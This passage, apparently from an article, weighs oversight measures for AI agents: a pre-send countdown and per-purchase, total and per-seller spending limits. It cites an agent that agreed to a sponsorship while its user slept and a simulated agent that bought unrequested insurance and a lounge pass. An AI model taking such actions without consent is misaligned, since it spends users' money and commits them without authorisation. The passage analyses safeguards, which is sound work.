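A delay gives the user time to object without requiring an answer. Gmail can already hold a message for up to 30 seconds after someone presses "send", and Yan suggests a similar countdown for agents. A satisfied user only has to wait. But the agent treats silence as consent, so the countdown protects only people who are looking at the screen. Thirty seconds would not have helped Heyneman, who was asleep when his agent agreed to the sponsorship. Holding the message until morning would have given him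 time to stop it, but an agent that waits that long to book a popular restaurant may lose the table.

Spending limits don't depend on anyone's attention, provided the bank or the harness enforces them. But the size of a payment is a poor guide to whether the user wants it. In Yan's simulated day, the ride the user had requested cost $35, while the insurance and lounge pass that nobody had requested cost $12 and $25. A limit of $30 per purchase would have blocked the ride and allowed the other two.

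Yan presented the actions to participants in one of two orders, and a total budget of $35 for the day would have worked in only one of them. When the ride came first, it would have used up the budget and left nothing for the extras. When the insurance came first, the budget would have covered it and left $23, too little for the ride. A limit that also named the seller, such as $35 for the ride company and nothing for anyone else, would have worked in either order, but the user would have to know in advance who needed paying.
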